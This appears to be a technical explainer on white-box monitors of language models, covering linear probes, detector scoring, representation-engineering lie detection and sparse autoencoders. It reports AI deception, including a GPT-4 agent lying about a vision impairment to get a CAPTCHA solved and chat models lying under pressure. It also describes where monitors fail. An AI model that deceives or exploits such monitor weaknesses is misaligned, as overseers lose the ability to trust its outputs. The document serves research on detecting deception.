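# White-box monitors of language models: what they detect, where they generalise, and how they relate to mechanistic interpretability

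## Activations, probes and how a detector is scored

White-box monitoring uses a language model's internal computations, and not only its text, to check whether the model is lying, making things up, sabotaging a task or helping with a harmful request. A black-box monitor gets only the prompt and the reply. Most research on white-box monitors dates from 2023 onwards, and the detector is often just a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers.

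People usually build white-box monitors because a model's text can mislead. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case from OpenAI's documentation in which an agent built on GPT-4 claimed a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The agent had written "I should not reveal that I am a robot" in a private scratchpad. Anyone who could read the scratchpad could catch that lie, but white-box monitors are meant for cases where no such note exists.

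### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector that was already there. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

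h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out in their survey of the field, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have written so far. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token, and most detectors take theirs from the residual stream. Somebody has to pick the spot. Marks and Tegmark, who wanted to know whether a model registers a statement as true, read LLaMA-2-13B at layer 15, over the punctuation mark that ends the statement.

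A single entry of such a vector seldom means anything by itself. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved a version of this for the final layer. If two models give identical output scores on all inputs, then under standard conditions an invertible affine transformation (a linear remixing of the entries plus a shift) links their hidden vectors at that layer. Entry 17 in one model therefore need not match entry 17 in the other.

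According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of an activation's entries. The dot product of an activation with that direction (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form, list several counterexamples to the strong form, and treat the hypothesis as a whole as a useful approximation.

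### A linear probe, worked by hand

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a label. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate probe to each of many layers in image classifiers. In one of these classifiers, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

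For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

where x is the activation, w holds one weight per entry, and b is an offset. The second line is the logistic function, which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Real activations have thousands of entries; three are enough to show the working. Take w = (1, −0.5, 2) and b = −2, and suppose the label is "this answer is a lie". For the activation x = (2, −1, 0.5) the score is 2 + 0.5 + 1 − 2 = 1.5, and the probability comes to about 0.82. For x = (0.5, 1, 0.5) the score is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability is about 0.27.

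The weights come from labelled examples. Logistic regression, the common method, adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. A cruder method, the difference of means, needs no fitting. It sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. If the lies average (2, −1, 1) and the honest answers average (1, 0, 1), then w is (1, −1, 0). The third entry is 0 because the two groups have the same average there. The first activation above now scores 3 and the second −0.5, which puts them on either side of 2, the score of the midpoint between the two group averages.

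Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose the model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the other feature, which helps it classify the training data. Marks and Tegmark made this argument in favour of the difference of means, and it matters again below, where they change activations instead of just reading them.

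Either way, someone must decide beforehand what to look for. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) lists this among the built-in limits of probing, because a probe can find only properties for which people have labels.

### Scoring the detector

A probe outputs a score, and its operator has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

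The ratio of bad to harmless cases does not affect AUROC. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool calls, treats this as an advantage because it allows fair comparison between models with different error rates. But it can also mislead anyone who has to run a monitor, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that would produce too many false alarms for the operator to handle.

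Evaluations therefore also need to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. This is the share of bad cases the detector catches when its threshold is set so that, say, 1% of harmless cases trigger an alarm. The two measures can differ widely. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that combined activations with outwardly observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set. It caught 64% of the bad cases with a threshold for at most 5% false positives, and 74% with a threshold for at most 10%. Adding activations improved on the observable signals alone, but the monitor still missed the 80% target the study had set in advance.

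Recall at a strict threshold can also be unstable. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. For one family of attacks on the model Mistral, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which reference examples the detector was given, while the overall AUROC hardly changed.

Then there is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is actually bad. Imagine a million responses of which 100 are bad, and a detector with 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

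| | Bad responses | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, fewer than one in a hundred. The share is this low because harmless responses outnumber bad ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. For about half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% with no loss of recall. The 9,999 false alarms are easier to tolerate if each one triggers a second automatic check than if it blocks an answer or takes up an hour of a human reviewer's time.

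Published results also show that precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls as the target behaviour becomes rarer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports on an activation-based detector of failing agents. At a 10% false-positive rate, a quarter of its alarms were real when 5% of runs failed, and 6% were real when 1% of runs failed. Precision also depends on which harmless cases the detector is tested on, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without a description of them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave about twelve false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of the traffic. Its precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% against harmless runs that resembled attacks.

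### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

If a probe for lying passes all of these tests, the activations contain information that a weighted sum can use to separate lies from honest answers. This does not show that the model has anything like a concept of lying, or that any later layer depends on the direction w. Researchers have argued about this distinction since well before anyone applied a probe to a chat model.

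One problem is that activations hold a lot of information even before training. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov's review therefore recommends comparing probes with baselines, such as a probe on a randomised copy of the model.

A probe can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this using probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only score well by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with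 a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real and control scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Their result is a main reason why researchers prefer linear probes.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this check to current models. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe might have scored well using position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat them by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263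 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is decent evidence that the real probes used more than position.

Control tasks do not rule out that a probe reads a real feature of the text other than the intended one. A truth probe, for example, might detect plausibility instead. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of simple statements about which country a city is in correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text. When the statements contained "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model still rates "France" as the most likely next country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets where the correlation was negative. Truth probes did not fail in that way, at least in the larger models, and they generalised better when the training data included statements together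 with their opposites.

A probe may correctly detect a property that the model never uses. Belinkov attributes this to the set-up, in which the model learns its task first, the probe learns a different task afterwards, and nothing connects the two. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover it.

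The stronger test is to change the activation and watch the behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did it by removal. They subtract from the activation whatever part of it lies along w:

x̃ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

With the weights from the example above, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) becomes roughly (1.33, −0.67, −0.83), and its dot product with w is zero. The procedure fits a new probe to what remains and repeats the subtraction until no linear probe can find the property. If the model then does worse at predicting words, it was using the information. Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy did not guarantee this drop in performance. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that the model was not using the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

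Marks and Tegmark instead added the direction. They gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the meaning of Spanish words, shifted the activations along a probe's direction, and measured how far the model moved from labelling false statements "FALSE" towards labelling them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. With training data about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore have very different causal effects. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, however, the gap almost disappears (0.55 against 0.58). And in the smaller model, a difference-of-means direction from the likely-text data, which is useless as a general truth detector,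 still scored 0.70, possibly because likely and true coincide almost perfectly in the Spanish statements. A successful intervention therefore shows that the direction affects the output, but not necessarily what the direction represents.

### From circuits to monitors

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour in terms of the components and connections that compute it. Barez and colleagues trace its modern form to 2020, when Olah and colleagues developed the Circuits programme in work on image models. A circuit is a part of the network's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Probing is older. The first studies appeared in 2015, and the method flourished from 2016 to 2019, mostly among linguists who studied what grammar neural networks had learned.

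In 2022 Burns and colleagues probed for truth without using labels. They paired statements that cannot both be true and searched for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. Three more papers appeared within weeks of each other in September and October 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that nobody has to name in advance. In *Representation Engineering*, published between those two papers, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) read concepts such as honesty from a chat model along a single direction.

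Researchers disagree about how monitors relate to mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues regard probing as an efficient first step that suggests where a property might be, which causal experiments then test. By their definition, a probe alone is not mechanistic interpretability. They accept probes alone for early detection and triage, but not as a basis for judging whether a model is safe. Zou and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. They start from whole representations, doubt that circuits can fully explain a neural network even in principle, and argue that their approach can already address many of the safety problems for which people want mechanistic interpretability. The disagreement may not matter to an engineer who only needs a working detector.

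If researchers regularly found the mechanism behind a behaviour by following up on a detector for it, that would be evidence that white-box monitoring is a precursor to mechanistic interpretability. It would be evidence against this if detectors worked or failed without anyone learning why.

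## Representation engineering (2023): reading honesty from a chat model

In 2023, Zou and colleagues built a monitor that scores every token of a chat model's reply for dishonesty, using one direction in each of several layers. They called the wider programme representation engineering and divided it into reading and control. Reading finds the direction for a concept such as honesty, which the monitor then uses. Control changes the model's activations along that direction to test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour.

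### Two earlier attempts to read truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model has to keep track of falsehood to predict text well, because a correction, for example, is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth". They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and always tested it on a topic missing from its training data. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. For OPT-6.7b, the weaker of the two models, the best of the five layers they tried was the 20th of 32, with 71% accuracy, while the last layer gave 64%. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true gave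 only 54%.

This approach needs labels, which is awkward if the aim is to catch a model out on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had replaced the labels with a logical constraint: "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to the same question. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each question out once with each answer and takes an activation from both versions. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe cannot simply read off the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises the sum of two losses:

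consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would therefore have zero consistency loss, so the confidence loss penalises this. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. With both probabilities at 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25.

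CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce more wrong answers. UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector should likewise stay accurate when a model gives more wrong answers, but this evidence comes from a single model because the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the others.

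### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues also look for their direction without labels. Their method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), is named by analogy with brain scans and has three steps.

The first step is to write text that brings out the concept. For truthfulness, a template gives the model a question and an answer, tells it to consider how truthful the answer is, and stops after "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". Because honesty is something the model does rather than judges, the researchers use a pair of opposite instructions for it. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other says "dishonest" instead. The same statement follows both instructions. When the researchers left out the template in a test on the pleasantness of everyday scenarios, accuracy fell sharply.

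The second step is to choose which tokens to take activations from. For truthfulness, this is normally the last token in the template, where the model is about to name an amount. For honesty, it is every token of the statement, on the reasoning that the model has to be honest or dishonest with each word it produces. A 20-token statement therefore yields 20 pairs of activations.

The third step subtracts the activations in each pair. Let h be the activation at the chosen layer and token. For truthfulness the two texts in a pair, s and s′, can be matched at random. For honesty, the superscripts + and − stand for the honest and the dishonest instruction:

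d = h(s) − h(s′)

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

After rescaling these differences, the method applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector v. The score of any new text x is a dot product:

score(x) = v · h(x)

Typically 5 to 128 stimuli are enough.

The factor (−1)ⁱ flips the sign of every other difference. The method would fail without it, because PCA begins by subtracting the average. For example, the four honest-minus-dishonest differences (2.1, 0.1), (1.9, −0.2), (2.0, 0.2) and (2.0, −0.1) have an average of (2, 0). This average is the signal, so subtracting it leaves only noise. With every other sign flipped, the points lie on both sides of zero and PCA returns (1, 0), the direction of the signal.

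PCA could equally well return (−1, 0), because it finds a line without determining which direction along it means "honest". Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the sign of the vector and the layer to read, although they describe the procedure as unsupervised and the PCA itself uses no labels. The losses in CCS likewise do not determine which output means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one.

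### Results on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used its hardest multiple-choice version. Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. As a second baseline, they asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in one of seven verbal grades. LAT picks the answer with the highest score along the reading vector. They built the vector from three different sets of stimuli: 50 science questions from the ARC benchmark, five examples that a LLaMA model wrote itself, and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

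| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Asking the model | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, ARC | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, self-written | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

Three unrelated sets of stimuli, two of them tiny, give nearly the same average, which is good evidence that the method finds something stable. Its advantage over simply asking the model varies more: over 20 points for the 7B model, 7 to 11 points for the 70B model, and close to nothing for the 13B model, where one of the three vectors does slightly worse than asking. For deciding whether access to activations is worthwhile, this comparison is the relevant one, not the comparison with standard scoring.

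The choice of layer also affects the score. For the 13B model with the sample questions, the layer picked on labelled validation data scored 54.2%, while the best layer in hindsight scored 64.2%. PCA on so few examples can also go wrong. On ordinary question-answering benchmarks, LAT on average beat prompting with the same number of examples, but Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs may score much lower. They attribute this to samples that happen to share some superficial feature, which PCA then picks up instead.

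The choice of token also affects what the vector responds to. When the prompt contained a user's guess at the answer, accuracy for the 7B model fell from 53.9% to 37.9% with readings from the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% with readings from the "ful" in the template's "truthfulness". By the last token, the model may already have mixed the user's opinion into its coming reply. The 13B model showed the same pattern. With the guess in the prompt, its last-token reading was slightly less accurate than asking the model (37.8% against 39.5%). The choice of token had a less consistent effect for the 70B model.

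### Truthfulness and honesty

A truthful model avoids asserting false things, while an honest model asserts what it believes. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Zou and colleagues use this distinction to interpret their table, attributing the low scores under standard scoring largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model has the right answer available but gives a different one.

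These results do not show that the model was dishonest. Standard scoring compares the probabilities of whole answers, and Azaria and Mitchell found that such probabilities depend on sentence length and how common the words are. A false answer can therefore score higher because it is short and uses common words. The labels in TruthfulQA also record what is true, not what the model believes, so showing dishonesty would require separate evidence of the model's beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) later tried to provide such evidence by asking a model related questions about the same fact and checking whether the answers agreed. Larger models gave consistent answers more often.

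Models can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that detects only falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

For their lie detector, then, Zou and colleagues needed a vector for honesty, and they used the paired instructions to get it. The statements that followed the instructions were all true ones from the dataset of Azaria and Mitchell. So the model never actually tells a lie in this training material. The activations differ only because the model has read "an honest person" in one case and "a dishonest person" in the other. The vector distinguished held-out examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy, but a direction that merely tracked the wording of the instruction would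 do that too. (Other researchers later trained deception probes on the same kind of pair, as the case of insider trading below describes.)

A better test is a lie that nobody ordered. The detector gives each token t a score by adding up the negated honesty scores of the middle 20 layers:

lie score(t) = −Σ v_l · h_l(t)

where l runs over those layers. The researchers applied the honesty vectors to Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a chat model without the usual safety training, in situations that gave it a motive to lie. In one, the model has copied a friend's homework and admits it to the teacher. In another, it has killed a person and says that it will claim self-defence to the police. A scan of the first 40 tokens, layer by layer, has visibly more dishonest activity in the second case. But the two scenarios also differ in subject, and a direction for violence or crime could produce the same picture.

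A third scenario is a fairer comparison because both versions use the same story. A student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model first outputs D−. When the prompt adds that the student must not get a bad grade, the model outputs B+ and the lie score rises. Even in the honest version, the model assigns a probability of only 39.8% to D and 37.3% to C, so a different random draw could easily have produced a lie.

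The detector also fired when the model was not lying. In the honest answer, it flagged the words "say that I did better" in a sentence about how tempting a lie would be. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures thinking about dishonesty as well as acting on it, but for a monitor it is a false alarm. A similar detector for immorality fired on "use the gun" in a harmless output, and they concede that this detector may not track intent. All of these scans are demonstrations, and the paper gives no false-positive rate, recall or AUROC for the lie detector, so we can't tell how often it would be wrong in use.

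### Four grades of evidence

Zou and colleagues do set out what it would take to make a stronger claim about a direction. They distinguish four kinds of experiment:

- Correlation: the direction predicts the concept, on familiar data and on new data.
- Manipulation: strengthening or weakening the activity along the direction changes the behaviour, which makes the link causal.
- Termination: removing the direction damages performance, so the model needed it.
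- Recovery: after the concept has been removed completely, putting the direction back restores performance, so the direction is sufficient.

The paper's results for honesty reach the second grade. Adding the honesty vector to the activations turned lies into honest statements in all the cases tried, and subtracting it turned honest statements into lies, such as the claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. The paper also measures control on TruthfulQA, using vectors from a separate pair of instructions, to answer truthfully or untruthfully. A fixed reading vector raised standard accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13B model. The much larger gains that the paper highlights, to as high as 47.9% and 54.0%, come from a different technique, which runs every input under both instructions and adds the difference between the two activations.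 This technique needs more than three times the computation, and because its vector changes with each input, its success only indirectly supports the single direction that the monitor reads.

"Representation Engineering" reports a termination test for utility, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a scenario is, but not for honesty. The utility results show why the grades of evidence are worth separating. Logistic regression gave the direction with the best classification accuracy, but steering along it barely changed what the model wrote. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that classified and steered well, but it failed the termination test because removing it did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. PCA and the difference of means did well on all three tests. The paper reports no recovery experiment for these directions.

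### Negation, and other things that resemble truth

Before *Representation Engineering* appeared, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) challenged both of its forerunners in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA-30b, and got similar accuracy, 81% to 83% on scientific facts depending on the layer. Then they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, which suggests that the probes responded to the familiar pairing of "earth" and "sun" regardless of the "not". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

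CCS did no better on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The probes reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. The lowest possible score is 50%, because accuracy is reported for whichever of the probe's two signs does better. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both losses perfectly. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this but did not.

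A better way of removing the grammatical difference might fix that failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have an argument that does not depend on it. The probabilities that a statement has or lacks the property "true and commonly believed" add up to 1, just as they do for truth. The same goes for countless other properties, so logical consistency cannot single out truth among them. Labels don't solve the problem either, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and those are mostly statements that people believe and textbooks repeat.

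*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues that unsupervised methods such as CCS can find something other than knowledge. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the problem arises because CCS removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the "Yes" or "No", and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. LAT makes a similar assumption when it takes the first principal component. The assumption is more likely to hold with LAT's template, which makes truthfulness the topic of the text. On one model, DeBERTa, LAT averaged 82% over six datasets, compared with 69% for CCS, but higher accuracy on those datasets does not answer the objection about common belief.

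In the main reply, Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction. Their experiments with negated statements, described earlier, largely answer the worry about negation. Levinstein and Herrmann may have seen so little benefit from negated training data because the probes they rebuilt were networks with several hidden layers, which can memorise their training set more easily than a linear probe can, but the two studies also differ in their models and data. *Truth is Universal* (2024) called the evidence for a linear representation of truth compelling, but described reliable lie detection as not fully solved.

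Whether that representation amounts to a belief is a harder question, and it is still open. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Harding: the pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be able to be wrong. Correlation tests the first condition, while manipulation and termination bear on the second. None of the four grades tests the third, which matters because an honesty detector has to follow the model's opinion even when that opinion is mistaken, and a dataset of well-known facts leaves those cases out. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated several lie detectors and judged that none supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, partly because activation probes weaken sharply on models trained to lie, as a later section discusses.

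### The case for working from the top down

Zou and colleagues treat their reading vectors as part of a separate approach from mechanistic interpretability, rather than as a first step towards finding circuits. They borrow a contrast from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought by connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across whole populations. They group mechanistic interpretability with the first and representation engineering with the second. They also compare mechanistic interpretability to chemistry and representation engineering to biology. Organisms consist of chemicals, but nobody would study an ecosystem molecule by molecule, and taking a complex system apart can hide the phenomena that emerge in it.

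They also have a strong practical argument. Finding circuits took a lot of manual work, and by 2023 researchers had done it for rather narrow abilities, such as working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. A single paper on representation engineering produced usable directions for honesty, morality, power, risk and several emotions. With 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, they extracted a direction for harmfulness from the chat model Vicuna-13B. The direction still classified instructions with over 90% accuracy when they appended a nonsense suffix that got past the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases. This would be valuable to any monitor, because the activations marked a request as harmful even when the model complied with it.

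Zou and colleagues doubt that circuits can ever fully explain a network. They cite evidence that networks withstand damage, which they call incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. In 2016, Veit and colleagues removed entire layers from image classifiers and found that this did surprisingly little harm, and studies in 2023 reported similar behaviour in language models.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A network can survive the loss of a layer because it performs the same computation in two places, or because a later layer compensates. In both cases there is still a circuit, but a larger one with redundant parts. One of the language-model studies the paper cites calls the effect self-repair, which is itself a mechanism researchers can trace. The findings are evidence against small, simple circuits, and against judging a component by what happens when it is missing. But a model that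 can compensate for a missing layer may also compensate for a missing direction, so the second point applies equally to the top-down approach, whose termination grade relies on the same kind of test.

"Representation Engineering" takes a milder position in its appendix. It accepts that representations arise from interactions among neurons, and recommends research at both levels to connect them. The structure of a transformer makes this look feasible. If a truth direction exists in the residual stream at layer 15, some earlier components must have written it there, and a researcher can look for them.

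*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and decoded the residual stream at every layer into the word it would predict. The lie began to form in the middle layers, at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply, before the model wrote any of its answer.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the probing results and ask how a truth direction could arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a line, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. This is close to what Azaria and Mitchell had guessed about the sun and the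 Earth. In this case, a detector led researchers to a mechanism. They worked it out in full only for the toy model, though they report a matching pattern in pretrained language models. The mechanism explains a direction that separates true from false text, but not one that separates honest from dishonest speakers.

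## Sparse autoencoders (2023): splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder learns from activations alone, whereas the probes and reading vectors described so far start from a chosen concept, such as truth or honesty. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. People then work out what each direction responds to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability adopted the method because they needed parts from which to build circuits, though they also hoped to use it for monitoring, among other things.

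### More concepts than neurons

In this section, a neuron is one entry of the vector inside an MLP. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monitor that used this neuron to detect Korean would also flag citations.

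The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative values to zero gives readings of 2, 0 and 0, which match the concepts' true strengths. If the first and second concepts are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the readings are 1, 1 and 0, so the right concepts are detected, but at half their strength. If all three are present with strength 2, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore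 works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Activations with thousands of entries can fit a great many directions that are almost at right angles, so any two of them interfere far less than in this example.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain the result with a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.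 Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and separated the concepts after training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model. Its encoder computes how active each feature i is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here x is the activation, eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for the feature, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions:

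x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty on activity. The directions dᵢ must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

In this example, the three directions above are both the encoder weights and the decoder directions, with b = 0, every cᵢ = −0.1 and λ = 0.2. The activation x = (1.9, 0.1) is roughly the first concept with a little noise.

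| Feature | Dot product with x | After adding the offset | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −0.86 | −0.96 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.04 | −1.14 | 0 |

The rebuilt activation is (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.36, for a loss of 0.38. Features 1 and 2 together could rebuild x perfectly, with activities of 1.96 and 0.12, but the loss would then be 0.41. The penalty thus favours using one feature over two, even when this leaves some error. The penalty also makes the active feature too weak, an effect researchers call shrinkage. An activity of 1.9 would match x more closely than 1.8, but the loss would be 0.39.

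In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand. Training adjusts them along with the other weights over billions of activations.

### A one-layer model taken apart

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion MLP activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. They most closely studied a dictionary of 4,096 features, excluding 460 that were never or almost never active.

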